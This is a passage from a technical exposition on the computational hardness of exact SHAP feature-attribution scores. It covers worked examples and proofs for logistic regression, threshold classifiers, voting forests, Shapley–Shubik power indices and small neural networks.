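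The logistic function of any nonzero fraction is irrational, so no algorithm can write out the average exactly. An average within 2^−(n+3) of the true one is enough for the proof, because the total error in the count then stays below 1/2 and rounding to the nearest whole number still works. As with Lemma 7, the proof does not rule out fast algorithms that are accurate to only a few decimal places.

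Naive Bayes classifiers treat the features as independent once the class is known. Exact Shapley scores for their class probability are also #P-hard to compute, because it has the same form as a logistic regression, as Van den Broeck and colleagues point out.

### Log-odds are easy only when features are independent

Explaining log-odds stops being easy when the features depend on one another. The NP-hardness result for a model that outputs a single feature, under a naive Bayes distribution, uses almost the same construction as Theorem 5. Let X0 be the feature that the model outputs, and let each other feature i be e^(m·ki) times as likely to be 1 when X0 is 1 as when X0 is 0. Learning that feature i equals 1 then adds m·ki to the log-odds of X0. With starting log-odds of −m/2 − mc, the expected value of X0, given that the features in a coalition S equal 1, is

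$$\sigma\left(m\left(\sum_{i \in S} k_i - c - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right).$$

This is the expression from Theorem 5, except that S is now a coalition instead of the set of features equal to 1 in a random input. The logistic curve is now part of the distribution rather than the model. A model that outputs X0 is linear, so even linear regression becomes hard to explain under this distribution.

The other value function, which pastes the coalition's values into random inputs, avoids this problem. A missing feature then contributes its weight times its mean, however strongly it depends on the other features, so the score is still wi(xi − μi). Marzouk and colleagues list exact Shapley values for linear regression as computable in polynomial time under this variant, even when the inputs follow a hidden Markov model, which allows long chains of dependence between features.

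### The label case, by subtraction

Explaining the label means explaining a linear threshold classifier, also known by the older name "perceptron". In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved that counting the inputs a perceptron accepts is #P-complete. Lemma 7 shows how to count these inputs using a SHAP solver, so computing exact SHAP scores for the label is #P-hard.

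The counting proof is simpler than that of Theorem 5. Consider two classifiers with the same weights and thresholds one unit apart:

- x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 ≥ 3 accepts five inputs, corresponding to the subsets {3}, {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} and {1,2,3}.
- x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 ≥ 4 accepts three inputs, corresponding to {1,3}, {2,3} and {1,2,3}.

The two classifiers give different outputs only on inputs whose sum is exactly 3, so 5 − 3 = 2 subsets have that sum. The same subtraction works for any list of numbers and any target. Two counts are therefore enough to solve the subset-sum counting problem, which is to count the subsets of a list that add up to a given number and is #P-complete.

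We can compute both counts from SHAP scores. For the input (1,1,1), the scores under the first classifier are 1/12, 1/12 and 5/24. They sum to 3/8, so Lemma 7 gives a count of 8 × (1 − 3/8) = 5. The second classifier is the one in the label row of the first table, and the lemma gives a count of 3 for it.

Barceló and colleagues take this route through an intermediate problem, #Knapsack, the problem of counting the subsets whose sum is at most a given number k. A classifier with threshold k + 1 accepts exactly the subsets that #Knapsack does not count, so the #Knapsack answer is 2^n minus the number of accepted inputs. They describe the #P-completeness of #Knapsack as well known but could find no proper reference, so they proved it themselves. Their proof uses the earlier subtraction, in this case the #Knapsack answer for k minus the answer for k − 1.

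When the target is half of the total, counting the subsets on one side of it is enough to find how many hit it exactly, because the complement of each subset above the target is below it. In the example, 3 of the 8 subsets are above the target and 3 are below, so 8 − 2 × 3 = 2 hit it. This is the uncorrected formula from Theorem 5, 2^n − 2^(n+1) E[F], with E[F] = 3/8. A steep logistic curve approximates the threshold, so the average probability in the example (0.37584) is close to the average label (0.375). The error terms in the proof of Theorem 5 only account for the difference between the curve and the threshold.

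Linear threshold classifiers also go by the name of weighted voting games, which become important when missing features take one fixed value.

Some explanations of these classifiers are easy to compute. Barceló and colleagues also studied the smallest set of features that guarantees the label whatever values the others take, and a greedy method finds it quickly for a linear threshold classifier. For the input (1,1,1) and the sum 10x1 + 20x2 + 30x3 − 35, the method first holds x3 at 1 because x3 adds the most to the sum. The sum is then −5 in the worst case. Holding x2 at 1 as well raises the worst case to 15, so {x2, x3} guarantees the label. For decision trees, by contrast, counting the accepted inputs is easy, but finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete. SHAP scores are hard to compute for linear threshold classifiers because they depend on how many inputs fall on each side of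 the threshold, which can't be determined from the worst case.

### The hard cases need long weights

The number of subsets doubles with every feature, but many subsets can share the same sum, and the output depends only on the sum. An algorithm can therefore keep a table of how many subsets have each sum. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the table grows as follows.

| Numbers so far | Sum 0 | Sum 1 | Sum 2 | Sum 3 | Sum 4 | Sum 5 | Sum 6 |
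|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | | | | | | |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | | | | | |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is the previous row plus a copy of it shifted to the right by the new number. The entry 2 in the last row is the number of equal-sum subsets. Multiplying each entry in the last row by the model's output for the corresponding sum, adding the results and dividing by 2^n gives the average output. The same table works whether the output is a probability or a label. For a non-uniform product distribution, the table stores probabilities instead of counts.

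Building the table takes at most n passes over it, and computing the average from it takes time proportional to the number of distinct sums. With 100 features and 16-bit whole-number weights, each weight is at most 65,535, so the table has at most about 6.6 million entries, which a laptop can handle, compared with about 10^30 subsets. The method also works with negative weights, where the number of possible sums depends on the total of the weights' absolute values.

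This algorithm is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that it is fast only when the whole numbers in the input are small. Adding one binary digit to every weight can double the table. With weights 1, 2, 4, 8, ..., every subset has a different sum, so 100 features would require a table of 2^100 entries, even though the largest weight has only 30 decimal digits. The #P-hardness proofs for logistic regression and linear threshold classifiers depend on weights whose number of digits grows with the number of features, because the partition problem that the weights encode is easy when they have few digits.

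Computing a SHAP score takes slightly more than one average. Coalitions can again be grouped by size, so the table needs only one row per size. For the score of x3 on the input (1,1,1), the table covers the other two features, whose numbers are 1 and 2. Each entry is the total, over all coalitions of a given size, of the probability of reaching a given sum.

| Coalition size | Sum 0 | Sum 1 | Sum 2 | Sum 3 |
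|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the label is 1 when the full sum is at least 4. If x3 is 1, it contributes 3, so the other two features must contribute at least 1. The rows then give 3/4, 2 and 1. If x3 is 0, the sum never reaches 4 and every row gives 0. As in the earlier calculation for x1, the changes in v are half the differences, or 3/8, 1 and 1/2. With the usual weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, the score is 1/8 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 11/24, as before. Using the same table with the logistic function instead of the threshold gives 0.4561, the probability score of x3. With 100 features and 16-bit weights, this larger table has up to about 650 million entries, which is large but feasible to compute.

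Barceló and colleagues proved that counting takes pseudo-polynomial time for linear threshold classifiers, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to SHAP scores. Its algorithm groups random inputs by the number of features on which they agree with x, whereas the table above is organised by coalition size. One equation in the derivation weights inputs by their overall probability instead of their probability given the coalition. Under the uniform distribution, this error loses a factor of 2^k for coalitions of size k, which can be checked with a model that always outputs 1. The conclusion still holds, because a table organised by coalition size gives the right sums in pseudo-polynomial time.

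Trained models do not usually have whole-number weights. Standard 64-bit floating-point numbers carry 53 significant binary digits, far too many for such a table. Rounding the weights first gives exact scores for a slightly different model, and how far these can be from the original scores depends on whether the model outputs probabilities or labels. If all 100 weights lie between −3.2 and 3.2, rounding each to the nearest 0.0001 keeps them within 16 bits and changes the log-odds of any input by at most 100 × 0.00005 = 0.005. The slope of the logistic curve is at most 1/4, so no probability changes by more than 0.00125 and no score by more than 0.0025. There is no such guarantee for labels, because rounding can flip the label of every input close to the threshold.

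Barceló and colleagues note that, even with long weights, a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the number of inputs a linear threshold classifier accepts to within any chosen percentage, without using randomness. This does not immediately give scores that are accurate to within a chosen percentage, because a score is built from differences between averages. If two averages near 0.5 differ by 0.001, an error of 1 percent in each can hide the difference or reverse its sign.

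### Averages of trees are easy, votes are hard

The same difference between a sum and a decision appears in tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. A random forest for regression averages the trees' numerical outputs, while one for classification can return the class that gets the most votes from the trees.

SHAP scores are linear, so if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. This makes the scores easy to compute for an average of decision trees, because under a product distribution one can compute each tree's scores in polynomial time and then average them.

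On this basis, Van den Broeck and colleagues listed random forests and additive tree ensembles among the models with tractable scores. *Updates on the Complexity of SHAP Scores* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) corrected this claim. The argument from linearity applies when the forest outputs an average, as in regression. The usual ways of picking a class, majority and weighted voting, are not linear, and Huang and Marques-Silva proved that computing exact scores is #P-hard for forests that use them. They add that several other papers, including some on TreeSHAP (the SHAP algorithm for trees by Lundberg and colleagues), had made or implied similar claims about forests. The correction does not affect the equivalence between scores and averages, which the new proof uses.

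The proof turns any CNF formula into a forest. For a formula with t clauses, the forest has one small tree per clause, which votes 1 when the clause is true and 0 otherwise, plus t − 1 trees that always vote 0. A majority of these 2t − 1 trees is t votes, and only the t clause trees can vote 1, so the forest outputs 1 exactly when every clause is true. Counting the inputs it accepts is therefore the same as counting the formula's satisfying assignments.

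For (x1 OR x2) AND (x2 OR x3), the forest has two clause trees and one constant tree. Under the uniform distribution, the two possible outputs have the following scores for the input (1,1,1).

| Output | Value for (1,1,1) | Average | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Score of x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trees voting 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/24 | 1/12 | 1/24 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 5/8 | 1/12 | 5/24 | 1/12 |

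We can compute the first row one tree at a time. Each of the two clause trees votes 1 on 3/4 of the inputs and the constant tree never does, so the average is (3/4 + 3/4 + 0)/3 = 1/2. The second row depends on how often both clause trees vote 1 on the same input, which we can't determine from their separate averages.

Exact scores are also #P-hard to compute for the wider families that use weighted votes, including boosted trees with a final choice of class, because voting forests are a special case of these families. According to Huang and Marques-Silva, the widely used library scikit-learn combines its forests by a weighted vote. Whether exact scores are feasible for a forest therefore depends on whether the user explains the average behind the decision or the decision itself. Marzouk and colleagues call this the contrast between soft voting and hard voting.

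Boosted trees for classification often sum the trees' outputs to get log-odds, then convert the log-odds to a probability with the logistic function. Exact Shapley values are easy to compute for the sum but hard to compute for the probability. Logistic regression on binary features is the special case in which each tree tests one feature and returns either 0 or that feature's weight, so Theorem 5 applies directly.

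Short weights make a single linear threshold classifier easy, but a majority vote of trees is hard even though every tree has a weight of 1. Applying the construction to monotone 2CNF formulas gives #P-hard forests in which no tree has even four leaves, and Bassan and colleagues prove in general that ensembles of constant-size trees are #P-hard. Votes among linear threshold classifiers with small weights, which are already small neural networks, are also #P-hard because the clause x1 OR x2 can be written as x1 + x2 ≥ 1.

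Limiting the number of trees does help. If we choose one leaf from each tree, the tests on the paths to these leaves either contradict each other or describe a set of inputs on which every tree's vote is fixed. Different choices give sets that do not overlap, so the forest is equivalent to a disjoint DNF formula, for which exact scores take time polynomial in the formula's size. Three trees of 16 leaves each give at most 4,096 combinations, but for 100 such trees the bound is more than 10^120. The running time is polynomial for any fixed number of trees, but that number appears in the exponent, and Bassan and colleagues show that under a standard assumption no algorithm can remove it from the exponent. They suggest that a few deep trees are easier to explain exactly than many shallow ones.

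## Does the hardness remain when missing features take one fixed value?

In baseline SHAP, every feature outside the coalition takes its value from one fixed reference input r, such as an all-black image or a customer with average data. Nothing is random any more, and the value function is

$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, r_{\bar S}),$$

where the features in S come from x and the rest from r. Each coalition now takes a single evaluation of the model, so following the definition takes about 2^n evaluations instead of 3^n.

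Baseline scores are easy to compute for some models. In linear regression, the score of feature i is wi(xi − ri). Marzouk and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for decision trees and for ensembles that average their trees' outputs.

For other models, the earlier hardness proofs no longer work. Those proofs added up the scores to recover the model's average prediction, and from it the number of inputs the model accepts. With a fixed reference r, the value of the empty coalition is f(r), so by the efficiency property the scores add up to f(x) − f(r). This sum can be computed by running the model twice, and it doesn't depend on how many inputs the model accepts.

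Even the full list of baseline scores does not always determine how many inputs a classifier accepts. The classifier x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 ≥ 3 accepts five inputs and x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 ≥ 4 accepts three, but for the input (1,1,1) and the reference (0,0,0), both have the baseline scores 1/6, 1/6 and 4/6. A hardness proof for baseline SHAP therefore needs a different starting point, and voting theory provides one.

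### A linear threshold classifier is a weighted vote

In a weighted voting game, each voter has a fixed number of votes, and a motion passes if its supporters' votes reach a quota. A linear threshold classifier with nonnegative whole-number weights has the same form when the input is all ones and the reference is all zeros. The features in the coalition are the supporters, their weights are their votes, and the threshold is the quota.

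When the features switch from 0 to 1 one at a time, the output changes from 0 to 1 exactly once, at the feature that brings the sum up to the threshold. A feature's baseline score is the fraction of all orders in which it is this pivotal feature. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed the same fraction in 1954 as a measure of power in committees, and it is now called the Shapley–Shubik power index.

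For weights 1, 2 and 3 and threshold 4, there are six orders.

| Order | Running sum | Pivotal feature |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1, 3, 6 | x3 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1, 4, 6 | x3 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 2, 3, 6 | x3 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 2, 5, 6 | x3 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 3, 4, 6 | x1 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 3, 5, 6 | x2 |

Feature x3 is pivotal in four of the six orders, and x1 and x2 in one each, so x3 scores 4/6 and the other two score 1/6 each. Although x2 has twice the weight of x1, they have the same score because each is pivotal only when x3 comes first and it comes second. Threshold 3 gives the same scores because the feature that brings the total to at least 4 in one order brings it to at least 3 in the reversed order.

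The gap between weight and power can be much wider. *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games* describes a family of games in which every voter has weight 10 except the last, who has weight 1. With weights 10, 10 and 1 and a quota of 11, any two voters can pass a motion, so all three have an index of 1/3. With weights 10, 10, 10 and 1 and a quota of 16, a motion passes only if at least two of the large voters support it, and their support is enough, so the small voter has no power.

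### One score can contain a count

More than two decades before SHAP, Deng and Papadimitriou (1994) proved in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* that computing this index, the Shapley value in weighted majority games, is #P-complete. As in the proof for the labels of logistic regression, they count the subsets of a list that add up to a target, but they read the count from a single score instead of the total.

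Take m whole numbers and a target K. Let each number be the weight of one voter, add an extra voter with weight 1, and set the quota to K + 1. The extra voter is pivotal exactly when the voters before it have a total weight of K. If every subset with this total has the same size k, each such subset contributes the same amount to the extra voter's index, which is therefore

$$\phi = \frac{k!\,(m-k)!}{(m+1)!} \times (\text{number of subsets with sum } K).$$

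Deng and Papadimitriou write this factor with k − 1 in place of k and m + 1 − k in place of m − k, which is correct only if k includes the extra voter. The form above matches the one in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2008).

The requirement that all solutions have the same size may look restrictive, but counting remains #P-complete under it. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra start from exact cover, the problem of choosing sets from a list so that every element is in exactly one chosen set. If there are 3k elements and every set has three, a solution always uses k sets. For six elements, take the sets {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, {1,2,4} and {3,5,6}, and write each as a number with a 1 in the position of every element it contains:

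111000, 000111, 110100, 001011.

The first two numbers add up to the target of 111,111, and so do the last two. With an extra voter of weight 1 and a quota of 111,112, the extra voter's index is 2 × (2! × 2!)/5! = 1/15. Multiplying this by 5!/(2! × 2!) = 30 gives the number of solutions, 2.

These weights have one digit per element, so they get longer as the problem grows. For short weights, the table of subset sums again gives a fast algorithm. According to *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025), a method by Uno computes the indices of all n voters in time proportional to n² times the quota. For 100 voters and a quota of one million, that is on the order of ten billion steps.

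### What kind of hardness each paper proved

Later papers often cite several works together for the hardness of the Shapley–Shubik index, but the results differ in strength. In *NP-completeness of some problems concerning voting games*, Prasad and Kelly (1990) proved #P-completeness for the absolute Banzhaf index, which weights all coalitions equally instead of averaging over orders as the Shapley–Shubik index does. They also proved that, for power indices in general, deciding whether a value is nonzero is NP-complete.

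*NP-completeness for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games* (Matsui and Matsui, 1998) uses the same extra voter with weight 1 to show that deciding whether the smallest voter has any power is NP-complete. It also proves NP-completeness for deciding whether the largest voter has strictly more power than the second largest. These results, too, show only that computing the index is NP-hard, which is weaker than #P-hardness.

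Deng and Papadimitriou could prove #P-completeness, which isn't possible for most SHAP problems, because n! times the index is the number of orders in which a voter is pivotal, and each order is easy to check. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra later strengthened the theorem by showing that the count sought in the original problem can be decoded from this number alone. They also showed that the two numbers can't always be equal, because the number of orders is never 7. It is even with four or more voters and at most 6 with three or fewer.

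Changing the weights of the coalitions does not remove the hardness. Yasuko Matsui states in *Complexity Results for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games* that an index is NP-hard to compute whenever it is zero for exactly those voters who can never change a result. Likewise, any score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features of a classifier is NP-hard to compute.

Approximating the index to within a constant factor is also intractable unless P = NP, since such an approximation would have to be zero exactly when the index is. An estimate with a small absolute error is much easier to get. The fraction of 10,000 random orders in which a feature is pivotal estimates its baseline score with a standard error of at most 0.005, though it can't reliably distinguish a tiny score from zero.

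### Baseline scores of neural networks

Marzouk and colleagues carried these results over to neural networks. They start from the dummy-player problem, which asks whether a voter is a dummy, meaning that no coalition's result changes when the voter joins. This problem is co-NP-complete. (The class co-NP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Here, a single coalition that the voter tips from losing to winning is enough.)

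Their sigmoid network has only one neuron. For a game with weights wi and quota q, it computes

$$f(x) = \sigma\left(m\left(\sum_i w_i x_i - q + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right),$$

so it is also a logistic regression model. Weights 1, 2 and 3, quota 4 and m = 10 give 10x1 + 20x2 + 30x3 − 35, the model used earlier for equal-sum partitions. For input (1,1,1) and reference (0,0,0), the baseline scores of its probability are 0.1656, 0.1689 and 0.6656, close to the power indices 1/6, 1/6 and 4/6.

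Marzouk and colleagues choose m so that a dummy's score is at most a small number ε and every other feature's score is above ε. A fast algorithm for exact baseline scores would therefore solve the dummy-player problem. They conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for sigmoid networks unless P = co-NP, which is equivalent to P = NP. The paper's summary table labels this case "NTIME-hard", but the appendix defines NTIME without a particular time bound, so the theorem is the better guide to what they proved.

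One step of the proof needs a small correction. When adding a feature turns a losing coalition into a winning one, the network's output can rise by as little as 1 − 2ε, but the proof uses 1 − ε. With the correct value, the lower bound on the score is slightly below ε for the published choice of ε. Choosing a slightly smaller ε and a correspondingly larger m fixes this.

The same neuron can be used to prove a stronger result than the theorem states, that computing baseline scores is #P-hard even for a single sigmoid neuron. Every coalition value differs from the voting game's 0 or 1 by at most σ(−m/2), so every score is within 2σ(−m/2) of the power index. The index is a whole number divided by n!. If σ(−m/2) is less than 1/(4 × n!), multiplying the score by n! and rounding gives that whole number. In the example, multiplying the scores by 3! = 6 gives 0.99, 1.01 and 3.99, which round to 1,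 1 and 4. For 100 features, m = 731 is large enough. Deng and Papadimitriou proved that computing the index is #P-hard, so computing the scores to enough digits for this rounding is #P-hard too.

The other network in the paper is recurrent, so it reads the features one at a time and updates a list of internal numbers after each. Its neurons use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with 0. Because a recurrent network applies the same update at every step, it can't add a different weight each time. Marzouk and colleagues solve this with a chain of neurons. At step j, the running total moves from neuron j to neuron j + 1, which adds wj if feature j is 1. After the last step, the network outputs 1 if the total has reached the quota.

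This network reproduces the voting game exactly, so a feature's baseline score is zero if its voter is a dummy and positive otherwise. (One line in the appendix reverses these cases, but the main text is correct.) Marzouk and colleagues list the decision version as co-NP-hard. More precisely, their construction shows that testing whether a score is zero is co-NP-hard and testing whether it is positive is NP-hard. Since the scores are the power indices, computing them is also #P-hard by Deng and Papadimitriou's theorem.

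The problem also remains hard for forests that decide by majority vote. Marzouk and colleagues add a switch feature to the earlier forest built from a CNF formula, so that each clause tree votes 1 only if its clause is true and the switch is 1. When the input is all ones and the reference is all zeros, turning the switch on changes the output exactly when the other features in the coalition satisfy the formula. The switch therefore has a positive score if and only if the formula is satisfiable, which makes the problem NP-hard. For (x1 OR x2) AND (x2 OR x3), the switch's score is 7/12. The four satisfying assignments with one or two 1s contribute 1/12 each, and the one with three 1s contributes 1/4.

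All these results extend to the SHAP variant that pastes the coalition's values into random rows of a dataset. If the dataset's only row is the reference, this variant equals baseline SHAP.

### Continuous features

The proofs so far use binary features, but many real features, such as income or temperature, are continuous. Marzouk and colleagues say that their hardness results for neural networks also hold for continuous inputs, but they give no proof. The following derivation, which is not from their paper, shows that hardness holds for linear threshold classifiers with continuous inputs.

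Take a weighted voting game with positive whole-number weights, total weight W and quota q. Let the classifier output 1 when the weighted sum is at least q − 1/2. For binary inputs, this gives the same labels as a threshold of q. Suppose we explain the input (1, …, 1) and draw each missing feature independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and small standard deviation s, instead of fixing it at 0.

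For a coalition S, the weighted sum is now the coalition's total weight plus Gaussian noise from the missing features. The total weight is a whole number, so it is at least 1/2 away from the threshold. The label can differ from the result of the vote only if the noise is at least 1/2 in one particular direction. Since the standard deviation of the noise is at most sW, the probability of this is at most

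$$\delta = e^{-1/(8s^2W^2)}.$$

Each coalition value is therefore within δ of the voting game's 0 or 1, and each score is within 2δ of the power index. Now choose

$$s = \frac{1}{W\sqrt{8\ln(5\,n!)}}.$$

Then δ = 1/(5 × n!), so n! times the score is within 2/5 of a whole number. Rounding gives the number of orders in which the feature is pivotal. An algorithm for the scores under this continuous distribution would therefore compute the power index, which is #P-hard to compute. Writing s precisely enough takes only polynomially many digits.

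For weights 1, 2 and 3, the formula allows a standard deviation of about 0.032. The coalition {x1, x2} has a total weight of 3, and with s = 0.03, the noise from x3 has a standard deviation of 0.09. This noise pushes the sum past 3.5 about once in 70 million draws, so the scores agree with 1/6, 1/6 and 4/6 to at least seven decimal places.

Like the earlier proofs, this one leaves room for fast rough estimates, because the rounding requires about 160 correct decimal places for 100 features.

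The explained input may also seem unrealistic, because a value of 1 is more than 30 standard deviations from the mean. Drawing each feature with equal probability from a narrow Gaussian around 0 or around 1 makes the input (1, …, 1) typical, and the average label is then close to the average over uniform binary inputs. If s is small enough to keep the difference between these averages below 1/2^(n+1), the sum of the scores again gives the number of binary inputs the classifier accepts, which is #P-hard to compute.

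## How do the proofs extend to neural networks?

A neural network consists of neurons in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. The first layer takes the features as inputs, and every later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it. If the activation is the logistic function, also called the sigmoid, a single neuron is a logistic regression model.

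Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing exact SHAP scores is #P-hard for sigmoid networks. An algorithm for all sigmoid networks would have to handle those with only one neuron, for which the problem is already #P-hard by Theorem 5. The problem is also #P-hard for networks that end in a two-class softmax, because this softmax is the logistic function of the difference between the two class totals.

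The hardness proof for a single neuron extends to deeper networks, including classes that exclude single-neuron networks, such as networks with exactly ten layers. Suppose a steep logistic neuron outputs a value h close to 0 or 1. Another neuron that computes σ(M(h − 1/2)) with a large M then outputs a value close to 0 or 1 on the same side, which is enough for the proof of Theorem 5. Repeating this step gives a network of any depth, and surplus neurons can have weights of 0.

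Extending Theorem 5 to networks by inclusion also keeps its main limitation, which is that a single neuron is hard to explain exactly only when its weights take many bits to write. Networks usually store each weight in 32 bits or fewer. Whether larger networks are hard to explain even with such short weights depends on their depth and width.

### A single ReLU neuron

Many networks use the ReLU function instead of the sigmoid. Exact Shapley scores are #P-hard to compute for a single ReLU neuron too. The following proof derives this from the subset-sum problem and is not taken from a published theorem.

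For whole numbers s and c, consider the combination

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s-c+1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-c) + \mathrm{ReLU}(s-c-1).$$

If s is below c, all three terms are 0. If s equals c, the combination is 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. If s exceeds c by t, the combination is (t + 1) − 2t + (t − 1) = 0. So the combination is 1 exactly when s equals c.

Now let s be the sum of a random subset of {1, 2, 3}, and let c be 3. Each column below represents one of the eight subsets.

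| Subset sum s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(s − 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| ReLU(s − 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| ReLU(s − 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Combination | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The number of subsets with sum 3 is 11 − 2 × 6 + 3 = 2, where 11, 6 and 3 are the outputs of three ReLU neurons summed over all inputs. Each neuron has weights 1, 2 and 3. On whole numbers, the difference between two ReLUs whose shifts differ by 1 is a step from 0 to 1. The differences between neighbouring totals, 11 − 6 = 5 and 6 − 3 = 3, are therefore the numbers of inputs that the linear threshold classifiers with thresholds 3 and 4 accept.

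A SHAP solver can be used to compute the sum of a network's outputs over all inputs, because the SHAP scores add up to the prediction minus the average output, a property called efficiency. For example, the neuron ReLU(x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 − 3) outputs 3 on the input (1,1,1), where the scores are 3/8, 3/4 and 9/8. These add up to 9/4, so the average output is 3 − 9/4 = 3/4, and the sum over all eight inputs is 8 × 3/4 = 6. Lemma 7 covers only yes-or-no classifiers, but it relies on efficiency, which holds for any numerical output.

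The result extends to the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant a instead of replacing them with 0. For an input z, the leaky ReLU equals a·z + (1 − a)·ReLU(z). The scores of the linear part a·z are easy to compute, so subtracting them from the neuron's scores and dividing by 1 − a gives the scores of the ordinary ReLU.

The hard cases occur only when the kink of the ReLU lies within the range of possible weighted sums. If the bias is so large that the weighted sum is never negative, the neuron is linear on every input and its Shapley scores follow from the formula for linear regression.

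### Hidden layers with a linear output

Suppose a network has one layer of ReLU neurons between the features and the output (a hidden layer), and the output is a plain weighted sum of these neurons:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

As with an average of decision trees, a feature's score for f is the sum of its scores for the individual neurons, with the score for neuron j multiplied by a_j. If the hidden weights are small integers, each neuron needs only a small table of sums, and the computation can handle each neuron separately.

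With 100 features and 8-bit weights, each neuron has at most about 12,800 different sums. Grouping these by coalition size as well gives a table of about 1.3 million entries per neuron for each score. A layer of 1,000 neurons needs 1,000 such tables. The output weights a_j can be any length, because they only multiply scores that have already been computed. The same method works for any activation, as long as the hidden weights are short.

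### What a second nonlinearity changes

Exact scores become #P-hard when the output neuron also applies a ReLU, even if every weight is 1 or −1. To see this, translate a CNF formula into a network. (This construction, too, is a derivation.) For each clause, the neuron

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \text{sum of the clause's literals})$$

acts as a flag for violations. If all the literals are 0, it outputs 1. If at least one literal is 1, it outputs 0. A negated variable enters the sum as 1 − x, so the clause (x1 OR NOT x2 OR x3) becomes ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3), which is 1 only for the input (0,1,0). The output neuron then computes

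$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \text{sum of the flags}),$$

which is 1 if no clause is violated and 0 otherwise. The network accepts exactly the satisfying assignments of the formula, so by Lemma 7 its SHAP scores reveal their number.

For (x1 OR x2) AND (x2 OR x3), the network is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_2-x_3)\bigr).$$

Removing the outer ReLU leaves a linear output. Comparing the network with and without the outer ReLU on the input (1,1,1) under the uniform distribution shows its effect.

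| Output | Value for (1,1,1) | Average | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Score of x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − sum of flags | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| ReLU(1 − sum of flags) | 1 | 5/8 | 1/12 | 5/24 | 1/12 |

Each flag is 1 on a quarter of the inputs, which is enough to compute the first average, 1 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. The second average also depends on how often both flags are 1 at once. This happens for the input (0,0,0), where the sum inside the outer ReLU is −1 and the ReLU raises it to 0. With many clauses, an algorithm has to account for how all the flags overlap, as with the votes in a random forest.

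Monotone 2CNF formulas produce especially simple hard networks. Every hidden neuron has two input features, every connection has a weight of −1, and every bias is 1. The table of subset sums is tiny for each hidden neuron, but it doesn't help with the output neuron, whose inputs are the flags. Flags that share a variable are not independent, so their sum can't be tabulated one flag at a time.

Classification networks usually end in a logistic function or a softmax, which also counts as a second nonlinearity. Let V be the number of violated clauses, and suppose the network outputs σ(m(1/2 − V)). Satisfying assignments then get a probability close to 1, and all others get one close to 0. With 100 features, m = 141 makes the total error over all inputs less than 1/2, so rounding the sum of the outputs gives the exact number of satisfying assignments. The weights of this network need at most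 eight bits plus a sign. For a network with one hidden layer and short weights, exact scores are therefore easy to compute for the log-odds but #P-hard for the probability.

### Binarized networks

Similarly, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) prove in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* that computing SHAP scores is #P-hard for binarized neural networks with just one hidden layer. In these networks, the weights and the neurons' outputs are all either −1 or +1. Each neuron computes a weighted sum, shifts and rescales it, and outputs its sign.

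The proof starts from a CNF formula with m clauses of three literals each, and encodes true as +1 and false as −1. Each clause has a hidden neuron with weight +1 for every plain variable in the clause, weight −1 for every negated one, and a bias of 3/2. A true literal therefore adds 1 to the neuron's sum and a false one subtracts 1. If all three literals are false, the total is −3 + 3/2 = −3/2, and the neuron outputs −1. If at least one is true, the total is at least 1 − 2 + 3/2 = 1/2, and it outputs +1. The output neuron adds up the hidden neurons' outputs with a bias of −(m − 1/2). When all m clauses are satisfied, its total is 1/2. Each violated clause lowers this total by 2, making it negative, so the network accepts exactly the satisfying assignments.

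There is a mismatch between this network and the paper's definition. The definition gives every neuron a weight of −1 or +1 for every input, but the clause neurons read only three features each, which amounts to weights of 0 for the rest. The theorem survives under the strict definition, although the network has to be larger:

- Give every feature x_i a copy y_i, so that the network has 2n features.
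- In each clause neuron, give x_i and y_i the same weight if the variable is in the clause, and opposite weights if it is not. When the copies agree, the variables outside the clause cancel out. The literals now count double, so a bias of 4 separates the violated case (−6) from the others (−2 or more).
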